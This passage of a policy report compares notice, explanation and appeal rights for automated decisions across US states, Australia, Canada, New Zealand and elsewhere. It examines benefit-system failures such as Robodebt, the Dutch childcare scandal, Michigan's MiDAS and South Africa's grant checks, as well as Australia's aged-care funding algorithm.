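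The first point is correct but incomplete. If a manager agrees with the software on 97 of 100 applications, both may be good at the job, or the manager may be copying. The applicant can't tell which, but the landlord can find out by having managers record a view before they see the score. One version of the August proposal listed this practice as evidence against the presumption. A wrong presumption would also burden companies fairly little if it only led to an extra letter. A full review would be a greater burden, but the commercial reasonableness limit already gives companies some protection there.

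The Chamber also objected to revealing scores and to naming every source of data. It fears that scores could help people work out how a model operates. A single score reveals little about a model, though thousands might reveal more. Naming sources could be hard for a company that buys data through several intermediaries, but a tenant who is told only that the data came from "public records" won't know which court or data broker to write to.

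Consumer advocates at the 26 October hearing warned against changes that would make it harder for people to understand a decision or correct the information behind it, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Other speakers defended the presumption. Businesses also wanted more time, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication. The department offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but the Chamber considered this too vague to plan around.

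### Who will enforce it?

Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November. People cannot sue under the Act. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation first, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post. That seems very little for a law covering every landlord, employer and lender in the state that uses such software.

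A court order may also delay enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, arguing in part that its ban on algorithmic discrimination violated free speech. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to ask the court to block the new Act. If it does, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains.

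Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes the order as barring action over violations that occur up to the end of that period, so it seems to do more than postpone cases. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, a landlord that sent no notices that January might never face a penalty.

The federal government supports the challenge. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in April the department moved to join xAI's case, its first intervention of this kind. In July the administration made a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling. Federal officials have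 mostly targeted duties about discrimination, so Colorado's notice and review duties look less exposed than the law they replaced, though xAI can still amend its complaint to attack them.

### California's narrower test

California's rules cover housing and health care but not insurance or public benefits. They apply only to companies that have yearly revenue above about $28 million, process the data of 100,000 or more consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Many small landlords will fall below all three thresholds, whereas Colorado has no exemption for size.

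For the rules to apply, the system must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business is exempt if a person who understands the output analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. This is close to the European and British approach. A Californian landlord would be exempt if its manager, like the one in Denver, read the references as well as the score.

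People the rules cover get more than they would in Colorado. The pre-use notice must explain what kind of output the system produces, what part a human plays, and how the business would decide if the person opted out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system used their data and what output it gave. The business must normally either let people refuse the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions systems.

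The business decides whether an applicant gets the opt-out or the appeal. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued the two almost equally. The opt-out may be more useful to a tenant, because she can use it while the flat is still available. But she has to decide before she knows whether the software would have favoured her.

### Australia's privacy policies

An amendment to Australia's Privacy Act is due to start on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation uses a computer program and personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The Act's examples include granting or refusing a benefit. The amendment also applies when the program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision, so it can still apply when an official is involved.

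The rule covers a wide range of decisions, but it only requires the organisation to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information the programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or support. The organisation does not have to tell people that a program was used in their case, explain the result or provide a human reviewer. Ruth would have to find her agency's privacy policy to learn that it uses computer programs in deciding whether to suspend payments. This is closer to a public register than to the notice people ask for in surveys. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act, so the rule does not apply to most private landlords.

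When Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so. Some of the other nineteen may not use that authority, so the figure doesn't prove that they were hiding systems. But a claimant reading those agencies' websites could not have told which of them automated decisions. The new duty should help, provided the commissioner checks the policies.

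In July 2026 the Australian government announced a framework for automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme had recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language information on departments' websites, and business rules open to independent experts. Claimants will have difficulty enforcing duties like these until they are in an Act.

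Australian social-security law treats a decision made by a computer as the department's own, so claimants can appeal it without showing that a machine was involved. They can ask a review officer to reconsider the decision and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

### Canada's graded duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and sets stricter requirements as the possible harm increases. Before using a system, a department must answer a questionnaire about it and publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels, which range from brief effects that are easy to reverse to permanent ones.

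At the lowest level, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results on a website. From the second level up, it must give people notice before the decision. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must also send an explanation with any refusal. At every level, the department must tell people about any existing way to challenge a decision.

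The directive would suit Ruth better than the American state laws, because it binds public bodies and its notice requirement might cover the selection of her claim. But her protection would depend heavily on the level assigned to the system. A department might place it at level two on the grounds that a suspension is easy to reverse by paying the money back, but a claimant who had lost her flat in the meantime would not consider it easy to reverse. The department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, so it has some reason to choose the milder answer, although outsiders can object once the answers are published.

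The directive is also an internal government policy. The Treasury Board can discipline a department that ignores it, but the directive sets no fines, and a claimant who goes to court would normally have to rely on general administrative law. The directive does not apply to the provinces, which run most Canadian welfare.

### New Zealand's wider automation

A 2026 bill in New Zealand is meant to let computers make more kinds of benefit decisions. Claimants can already ask a committee to review a benefit decision. The committee has two ministry officials who took no part in the decision and one member from the community. Claimants can then appeal to an independent authority. These rights apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

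Government bodies including the Ministry of Social Development have also signed the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary promise to explain how algorithms inform decisions and to offer a way to challenge those decisions. A voluntary promise was easier to accept when staff made more of the decisions. If the wider powers extend to suspensions, mistakes like the ministry's wrongful suspensions in 2026 could affect many people before an official looked at any of their files. Review on request would correct those mistakes only for people who applied for it, and they would already have gone without money.

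| Law | Trigger | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | State ends welfare payments | Before payments stop | Detailed reasons | Hearing before payments stop | Courts |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Output materially influences a private body's decision | Public posting, then a letter within 30 days of an adverse decision | The system's role; duty to give reasons disputed | On request, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general only; on hold |
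| California, from January 2027 | System substantially replaces a person at a covered business | Before use | On request | Appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | State regulators |
| Australian Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Program makes or directly supports a significant decision | Privacy policy | None for individuals | None; benefits law provides an appeal | Information Commissioner |
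| Canadian directive | Federal system makes or assists a decision | Before the decision, from level two | Fuller at higher levels | Person makes the final decision at levels three and four | Treasury Board |
| New Zealand benefits law | Any benefit decision | Voluntary charter | Voluntary charter | Committee, then independent appeal | Appeal authority |

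## What happened in benefits systems that gave people no notice or no person to appeal to?

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and South Africa have used automated systems that wrongly refused many people benefits or demanded money back from them. Few of those people knew how the system had reached its decision, and many could not find an official who would change it. Better notice and a working appeal would have protected some of them. But many of the worst errors came from rules that were unlawful or far too harsh, and appeals did little to change those rules. In Australia, hundreds of people won at a tribunal, but the department kept sending other people the same kind of debt.

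### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Claimants with jobs had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that figure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly between the fortnights of the year, and looked for fortnights in which the average exceeded the earnings the person had reported. The department then asked the person to prove that the reports were right. If they failed, it demanded the money back.

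Suppose a student named Sam studies for the first half of the tax year and works full-time for the second. He earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights and $2,000 in each of the next 13, for a total of $26,000. While he studies, he claims $500 a fortnight in benefits and correctly reports no earnings. He stops claiming when he starts work.

The computer divides Sam's $26,000 by 26 and counts him as earning $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, by this calculation he should have received $100 a fortnight instead of $500. Over 13 fortnights, the $400 difference adds up to a debt of $5,200. The department also added a 10 per cent recovery fee, so it would ask Sam for $5,720 even though he owes nothing.

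All the figures that Sam and his employer supplied are correct. The mistake comes from averaging, which works only for people who earn about the same all year. Averaging was bound to fail for many students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who advised the later inquiry.

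### What the letters and phone lines offered

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined the cases that looked most like overpayments and often asked the claimant and the employer for more information. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that Robodebt removed this step. The department gave people an income figure and left them to contradict it. If they didn't reply, the department assumed they owed the money. It could then take instalments from their benefits, seize their tax refunds or send debt collectors.

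The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone might need payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. The department could have asked the employer for them, as its officers used to do.

The letters gave no phone number or reasons, and people who phoned or visited an office often could not get the problem resolved, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Sam would have learned that his records did not match, but not that a computer had spread his earnings across months when he had no job. So he might have seen that the $26,000 was right and confirmed it, and the department would then have averaged that figure.

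After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems claimants had faced. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. But in-house lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. Clearer letters could have helped Sam find his payslips, but the debts of people without payslips would still have been unlawful.

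### Why winning at the tribunal changed so little

Sam could have appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department and could look at any of these debts afresh and cancel them. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. Roughly four in five of the decisions that took a view on the method went against the department.

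In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, asked the department to explain its legal position and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and the written arguments it sent did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging the ruling, but the department continued to average other people's incomes.

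It could do so because the tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. If the department had appealed, the case would have gone to the second tier, where decisions usually became public. Kyrou reports that an official recommendation in May 2018 was against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". In later cases, the department did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, and officials did not tell their own secretary about the adverse decisions.

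The department's excuse was that some tribunal members had accepted averaging. If it really thought the law was unsettled, it had good reason to ask the second tier for a ruling. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme concluded that silence had shielded the government from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme the same year, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. By then it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

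### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). She judged that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. On the evidence she heard, welfare fraud was minuscule.

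Several of her 57 recommendations are about notice and access to staff. She wanted the benefits agency to explain its processes in plain language, to let people deal with it online, by phone or in person, and to stop pursuing a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. She also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. An auditor could have tested averaging on a few invented cases like Sam's before the agency sent the first letter.

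Other recommendations would stop a department from keeping its tribunal defeats private. The tribunal's successor must now publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It can compel a department to attend a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal, thinks these powers would have forced the government to confront the problems with Robodebt by March 2017. A department could still try to avoid a published ruling by giving in to each claimant who had a good lawyer.

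Individual officials have faced limited consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney renewed the call for a law on automated decisions.

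### A Dutch rule that judges upheld

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance, but they must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and a mother could prove only €1,800 of her €2,000 share, the authority could demand the full €10,000 back because of the missing €200.

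The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which applications officials would check. In 2020, the Dutch data-protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this scoring. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who checked high-scoring applications could not see why the model had chosen them. Officials could look for mistakes in the papers, but could not tell when an applicant's foreign nationality had contributed to the score.

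Parents didn't know about the score either. The authority often asked them for more evidence without saying what was missing. Some parents who requested their files got pages that officials had mostly blacked out.

The parents could appeal to people, and many went to court. They usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, read the law as requiring full repayment. Human review was therefore little use to a parent with a €200 gap, since the reviewer had to apply the same rule. The court changed its interpretation only in October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that lawmakers, officials and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

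### Accusations of fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. For almost two years, the system could find people guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the person didn't reply, the system could treat that as evidence of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a $5,000 debt before interest.

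A federal appeals court described these practices in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter, an error later repeated in Robodebt. Its questionnaire included a question about whether people had intentionally given false information, but not the facts that had led the system to flag them. People had thirty days to appeal, but someone who never saw the message could miss the deadline and first learn of the accusation when the state took their tax refund.

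The Contrarian reports that 93 per cent of the system's flags were wrong and that the state paid $20 million. The 93 per cent comes from an early check of about 22,000 cases. The agency finished its review in 2017 and found that 85 per cent of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much staff helped. But staff involvement was a weak safeguard if more than four in ten of those findings were still wrong.

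### South Africa's appeals without new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with little or no income. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. The benefits agency checks their names against government databases and asks their banks how much money came in that month. The agency refuses the grant if the total is above R624.

Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed applicant who collects money from relatives and spends it on an aunt's funeral. The automated check counts the money that passed through the applicant's account as means of support, and the applicant gets no chance to explain.

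In January 2025 the High Court ruled for two groups that had challenged the system. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) held that "income" means regular money from work or investments, so a one-off collection for a funeral does not count. The judge also found the online-only rule, the bank check and the database checks unreasonable. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The applicants cited 2021 research suggesting that the agency was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

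Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the stricter rules began. The government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 that month, so the drop doesn't measure wrongful refusals. It raised the limit to R624 later that year, after another lawsuit.

An appeal could not help the person with the funeral money, because the rules barred any evidence that an applicant had not supplied at the start, and the online form had nowhere to upload it. The government conceded in court that this was too narrow. The tribunal examines agency records, bank checks and income databases in each case, according to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined*. People must file a separate appeal for each refused month and may wait 60 to 90 days for an answer.

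The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026 and has reserved judgment. Counsel for the groups told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Nearly all of those people may be ineligible, but the failure rate could also be this high if the tribunal were rechecking the same faulty records.

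The state's counsel replied that refused applicants learn the reason and can correct their details in the relevant database. Twala had already called it absurd to make applicants keep the government's own databases up to date. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The department pointed to new kiosks in its offices, but opposing counsel said only some offices had them.

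The department's better argument was that its staff could never process 15 million people by hand, but it doesn't have to do that to offer a real appeal. If an official spent ten minutes on each of 12 million appeals a year, the work would take two million hours, which is about 1,250 full-time jobs. There should also be fewer appeals if the bank check stopped counting funeral collections as income.

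Money is probably a larger obstacle than staff. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for about 10.5 million. The Treasury told the appeal court that the wider relief the groups want could cost up to R139 billion a year. A fairer appeal would make the grant more expensive, so the government has a reason to prefer a narrow appeal. Twala found that the government had used the checks to reduce the number of successful applicants and save money, and held that this was unlawful.

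### What could notice and appeal have cured?

| Programme | What people learned | What they could contest | Who could change the result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | That their income records differed | The debt, if they had old payslips | A tribunal, one debt at a time | Unlawful averaging |
| Dutch childcare allowance | That they had to repay; nothing about the score | The demand, often without knowing what was missing | Courts, which upheld the rule until 2019 | A harsh rule and discriminatory selection |
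| MiDAS | That the agency suspected fraud, if they saw the message | An accusation without the facts behind it | An appeal judge, within 30 days | Automatic findings of fraud |
| South African grant | That the agency had refused them | The refusal, without new evidence | A tribunal using the same data | A wrong definition of income and outdated data |

Notice would have helped most in Michigan. Many people there had an answer to the accusation and could have taken it to a judge, but they missed the deadline because the agency had written to an account they no longer used. A letter to their home address listing the suspicious weeks and earnings would have given them a fair chance to respond, though it would not have stopped MiDAS from generating the accusations.

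Individual appeals work best when the problem is bad data. If a South African database still lists someone as employed, she can show an official her termination letter. This only works if the appeal allows new evidence and she can access it without a smartphone. The agency should also correct the record afterwards, or she may lose the grant again next month because of the same entry.

A reversed burden of proof is harder to fix with an appeal, because appeals favour people who keep their paperwork. Under Robodebt, two students with the same earnings could have had different results because one had thrown away her payslips. The remedy is to make the agency prove the debt before it asks for money.

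An explanation can help expose an unlawful rule. A lawyer who saw Sam's calculation, for example, would have found the mistake in minutes. But notice and a single appeal can't correct the rule itself, so someone still has to stop the agency from using it on other people.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge to an algorithm can fail. The person may get no reason, get a reason but no evidence to test it, have nowhere to take the evidence, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win and see nothing corrected. The South African tribunal and the Michigan questionnaires fit this list easily. Robodebt fits less well, because the people who won did get their own debts set aside, but their wins did not extend to everyone else's debts.

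Stewart also compared 168 legal disputes over algorithms. People who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 finished cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Much of the difference probably comes from which cases lawyers took on, as Stewart acknowledges, and 11 cases is a small number. Stewart proposes letting people change a system's inputs to see whether the result changes. Sam, for example, could have entered his real fortnightly earnings and seen the $5,200 fall to zero.

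### Secrecy about who gets checked

When a system only chooses whom to investigate, nobody receives a decision to appeal. The Dutch system SyRI combined records from many public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law behind it did not require the government to tell people when it filed a risk report on them. The government also kept the model secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid being flagged.

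In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but struck down the legislation behind the system. The government would not disclose how the system worked because it wanted to keep that information from fraudsters, so the judges could not tell whether it discriminated or intruded too far into people's lives.

Britain's DWP makes a similar case for keeping some criteria secret in its trial of the model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews began in 2022 and will continue until 2031, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson note in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026) that millions of claimants will go through one in the coming years.

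The department promises that staff will make every decision on a selected claim and argues that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, has said the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly, IBTimes UK reports.

The promise about staff makes this trial different from Robodebt. The model doesn't calculate debts, and an official has to find an actual mistake before changing anyone's payment. If the model wrongly selects a claimant, she faces lost time and worry, and may lose a payment if staff suspend her claim during the review, but she should not be charged a debt she doesn't owe.

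Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab reply that claimants don't learn enough about why the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) chose them. They also point out that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch likewise complains that reviews demand documents "with minimal explanation".

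Staff who review claims carefully can't correct for a model that selects claims unfairly. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 claimants, and the department has overpaid 1,000 people in each. A model sends 3,000 claims from the first group for review and 1,000 from the second, and is no better than chance at finding the mistakes within each group. Even officials who make no errors will find 300 overpayments in the first group and 100 in the second. They will also review 2,700 people in the first group who were paid correctly, compared with 900 in the second. If the department trained its next model on those results without allowing for the different review rates, the first group could look three times as risky as the second.

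Without publishing the model, the department could tell each claimant that a model had selected their claim and which subject the review would cover, such as savings or housing costs. It could also review some claims at random and publish how often those contain errors. The department once expected about 30 per cent of reviews to find a mistake, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, and the researchers put the figure at 21 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the selection works unless it can be compared with the error rate in random reviews. If that rate were 20 per cent, a model that found errors in 21 per cent of reviews would be little better than random selection, and keeping it secret would have very little value.

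### Did the scandals change public opinion?

There is little evidence that Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair changed public opinion. *Robodebt* (2022) quotes one recipient who told an Australian Senate committee, "I really lost my trust in the government", but people who testify to an inquiry are not a representative sample of the public. The Dutch government's resignation shows that the childcare affair mattered in politics, but not that Dutch people came to think differently about automated decisions, since many of them may have blamed the ministers and the tax officials.

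Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, argued that departments must be open about machine learning because without public trust the government is "doomed to fail in this area" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). He cited no poll to support this prediction.

To detect whether a scandal changed public opinion, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question about automated benefit decisions before and after it, ideally also in a country that had no scandal. The closest available evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, in which concern about AI in benefits rose between 2022/23 and 2024. But few people in the later survey had heard of AI being used this way, so news about particular benefits systems can explain little of the rise.

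## How do notice and appeal work in health and care decisions?

A patient whose doctor uses AI in treatment may never hear about it and has no decision letter to appeal. Insurers and public agencies that use AI to decide what care to pay for usually send a letter when they refuse and offer a way to challenge the refusal, but the letter often doesn't mention the algorithm. The person handling the case may also be unable to override the result. In Australia's home-care programme, a trained assessor can spend three hours with someone and still have no power to change the funding level that a computer assigns.

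### When a doctor uses AI

Suppose Maria has a chest scan. Software marks two spots, a radiologist decides that one is harmless, and Maria's doctor tells her about the other. She takes what she hears to be her doctors' opinion. No general US federal law requires them to mention the software, so she might learn about it only from a consent form or the hospital's website.

Some states require more. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a person. They can omit the label if a licensed professional reads the message first. The law doesn't cover software that reads scans. Texas's House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, is broader. Health-care providers must tell patients about AI used in their treatment by the day treatment begins,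 except in an emergency. They can do this with a web link.

The Texas law is closer to what patients say they want, since about four in five Americans in Pew's survey wanted to know if AI was making a diagnosis or analysing their scans. California waives the notice once a professional has checked the text, but that check probably wouldn't remove patients' interest in knowing, since a majority in Pew's survey wanted to hear even about AI that schedules appointments.

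If Maria doubts the diagnosis, she can ask for a second opinion, which is the closest thing to an appeal in ordinary treatment. But a second radiologist who sees the software's marks on the image may look where the marks are and miss the same tumour. Maria could ask for someone to read the scan without the marks, but only if somebody has told her about them.

Doctors can reasonably object to telling patients about every AI program, because they remain responsible for the diagnosis and a warning about AI might put someone off a useful test. These are good reasons to keep the notice short, but weaker reasons to say nothing about software that helps decide whether someone has cancer.

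### From an interview to a funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for nursing, cleaning and other help so older people can stay in their own homes. It began on 1 November 2025 and has eight funding levels, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Officials told senators at a hearing that about 24 per cent of these assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

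An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level in three steps, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). It works out what the person can do, how well her current support meets her needs, and whether anything makes her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and support. A separate algorithm decides her priority, which affects how long she waits.

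Joan, a hypothetical 84-year-old applicant, can't shower alone. Her daughter helps her at weekends but not during the week, and Joan's memory is getting worse. The assessor ticks a box for each of these, then notes in a free-text field that Joan twice left the gas on last month. The assessor can use the note when writing Joan's support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use free text, so the note doesn't affect how much money she gets for the plan.

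Joan could not have worked out her level from the published rules. An official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that the rules set out the first two steps but not the equations for the third. The same official thought outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That may be true of the mathematics, but an applicant can't check the third step without seeing its equations.

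### Why the assessor could not change it

Assessors can override the tool to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they can't move Joan from level 3 to level 4. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that the legal criteria for each level left no room for a different result. It also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

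The department's main argument for this is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told senators that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors set about 20 to 25 per cent of approved packages at the highest of the old levels, but as many as 60 per cent in some areas. A gap that large is a good reason to worry about assessors' discretion, though some areas may have had frailer applicants.

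Still, an algorithm can treat people consistently but incorrectly. If it gives too little weight to memory loss, it will underfund everyone like Joan by a similar amount, wherever they live. An article in the Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, explains that the designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support people would need. They did not publish evidence on whether people who received that support did well. An error of one level could cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

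Officials told the Senate that the assessor's real decision is to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately, and then to run the algorithm. This matters because a wrong answer about whether Joan can shower could change her level. But it would probably fail the British test of meaningful involvement, because the assessor can't change the algorithm's result. If the only way to get Joan more help is to record that she can't dress herself, some sympathetic assessors may do so even if it isn't true, which would make the department's data less accurate.

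The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed data from a 2023 trial of about 22,000 assessments, had advised the government that it would be prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it set anyone's funding. The firm had not examined whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. In an earlier, smaller trial with actors, assessors could still override the result.

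### What happened when people asked for a review

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. The Medical Republic reported that a Senate inquiry had heard of around 800 such requests. The Aged Care Guide later reported 989, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. Neither figure measures how often the algorithm is wrong, because many people may not have known enough about their result to dispute it, and others may have disputed a correct one.

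The share of decisions changed on review depends on which requests are counted. By the time of the Senate hearing, officials had finished 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13 per cent. By early June they had finished 606 and changed 132, or 22 per cent. But applicants had withdrawn 215 of those 606 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions that the department either confirmed or changed, it changed 59 per cent.

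That is a high rate for a system whose results assessors are not allowed to change. Reviewers probably found wrong answers in the form, or new facts, and ran the algorithm again. Such a review could help Joan if the assessor had forgotten to record her memory problems. It would help her much less if every answer was right but the formula gave memory too little weight. The 215 withdrawals may include people who got what they needed from a fresh assessment, as well as people who gave up or died.

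### The attempt to restore human judgement

Senators voted for a bill to bring back the override, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored the bill, which would let a qualified assessor replace the tool's result after deciding that it had understated someone's needs or priority.

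The bill would let assessors correct results that are too low but not ones that are too high. This protects applicants, but every override would cost money. Moving 10,000 people up one level would cost between A$53 million and A$200 million a year. The government says aged-care funding is limited, so it might have to lengthen the queue or lower the funding at each level to pay for overrides. More than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026.

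The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He called the system a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on independent audits. The department had published information about the algorithm that month, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

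Anderson did not test whether the results were clinically correct. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* describes many of them as inappropriate, but the investigation could not establish how often they were. The department says it used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. The Ombudsman objects that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws. No one has publicly shown whether the current algorithm is accurate.

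The Ombudsman wants delegates, the officials who sign the decisions, to be able to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government prefers a narrower route. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that a delegate would look at the tool's result and could send on cases the tool hadn't captured, which he called outliers. The government expects to open this route in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

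In November a Senate committee's interim report urged the government to change the law at once so that a person could intervene during the assessment itself, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor who has just met Joan could then correct her level that day, whereas an escalation or a review sends her case to someone who knows her only from the file. The department could also learn from overrides if it recorded the reasons for them. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, officials couldn't tell them.

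### Letting a computer judge disability needs

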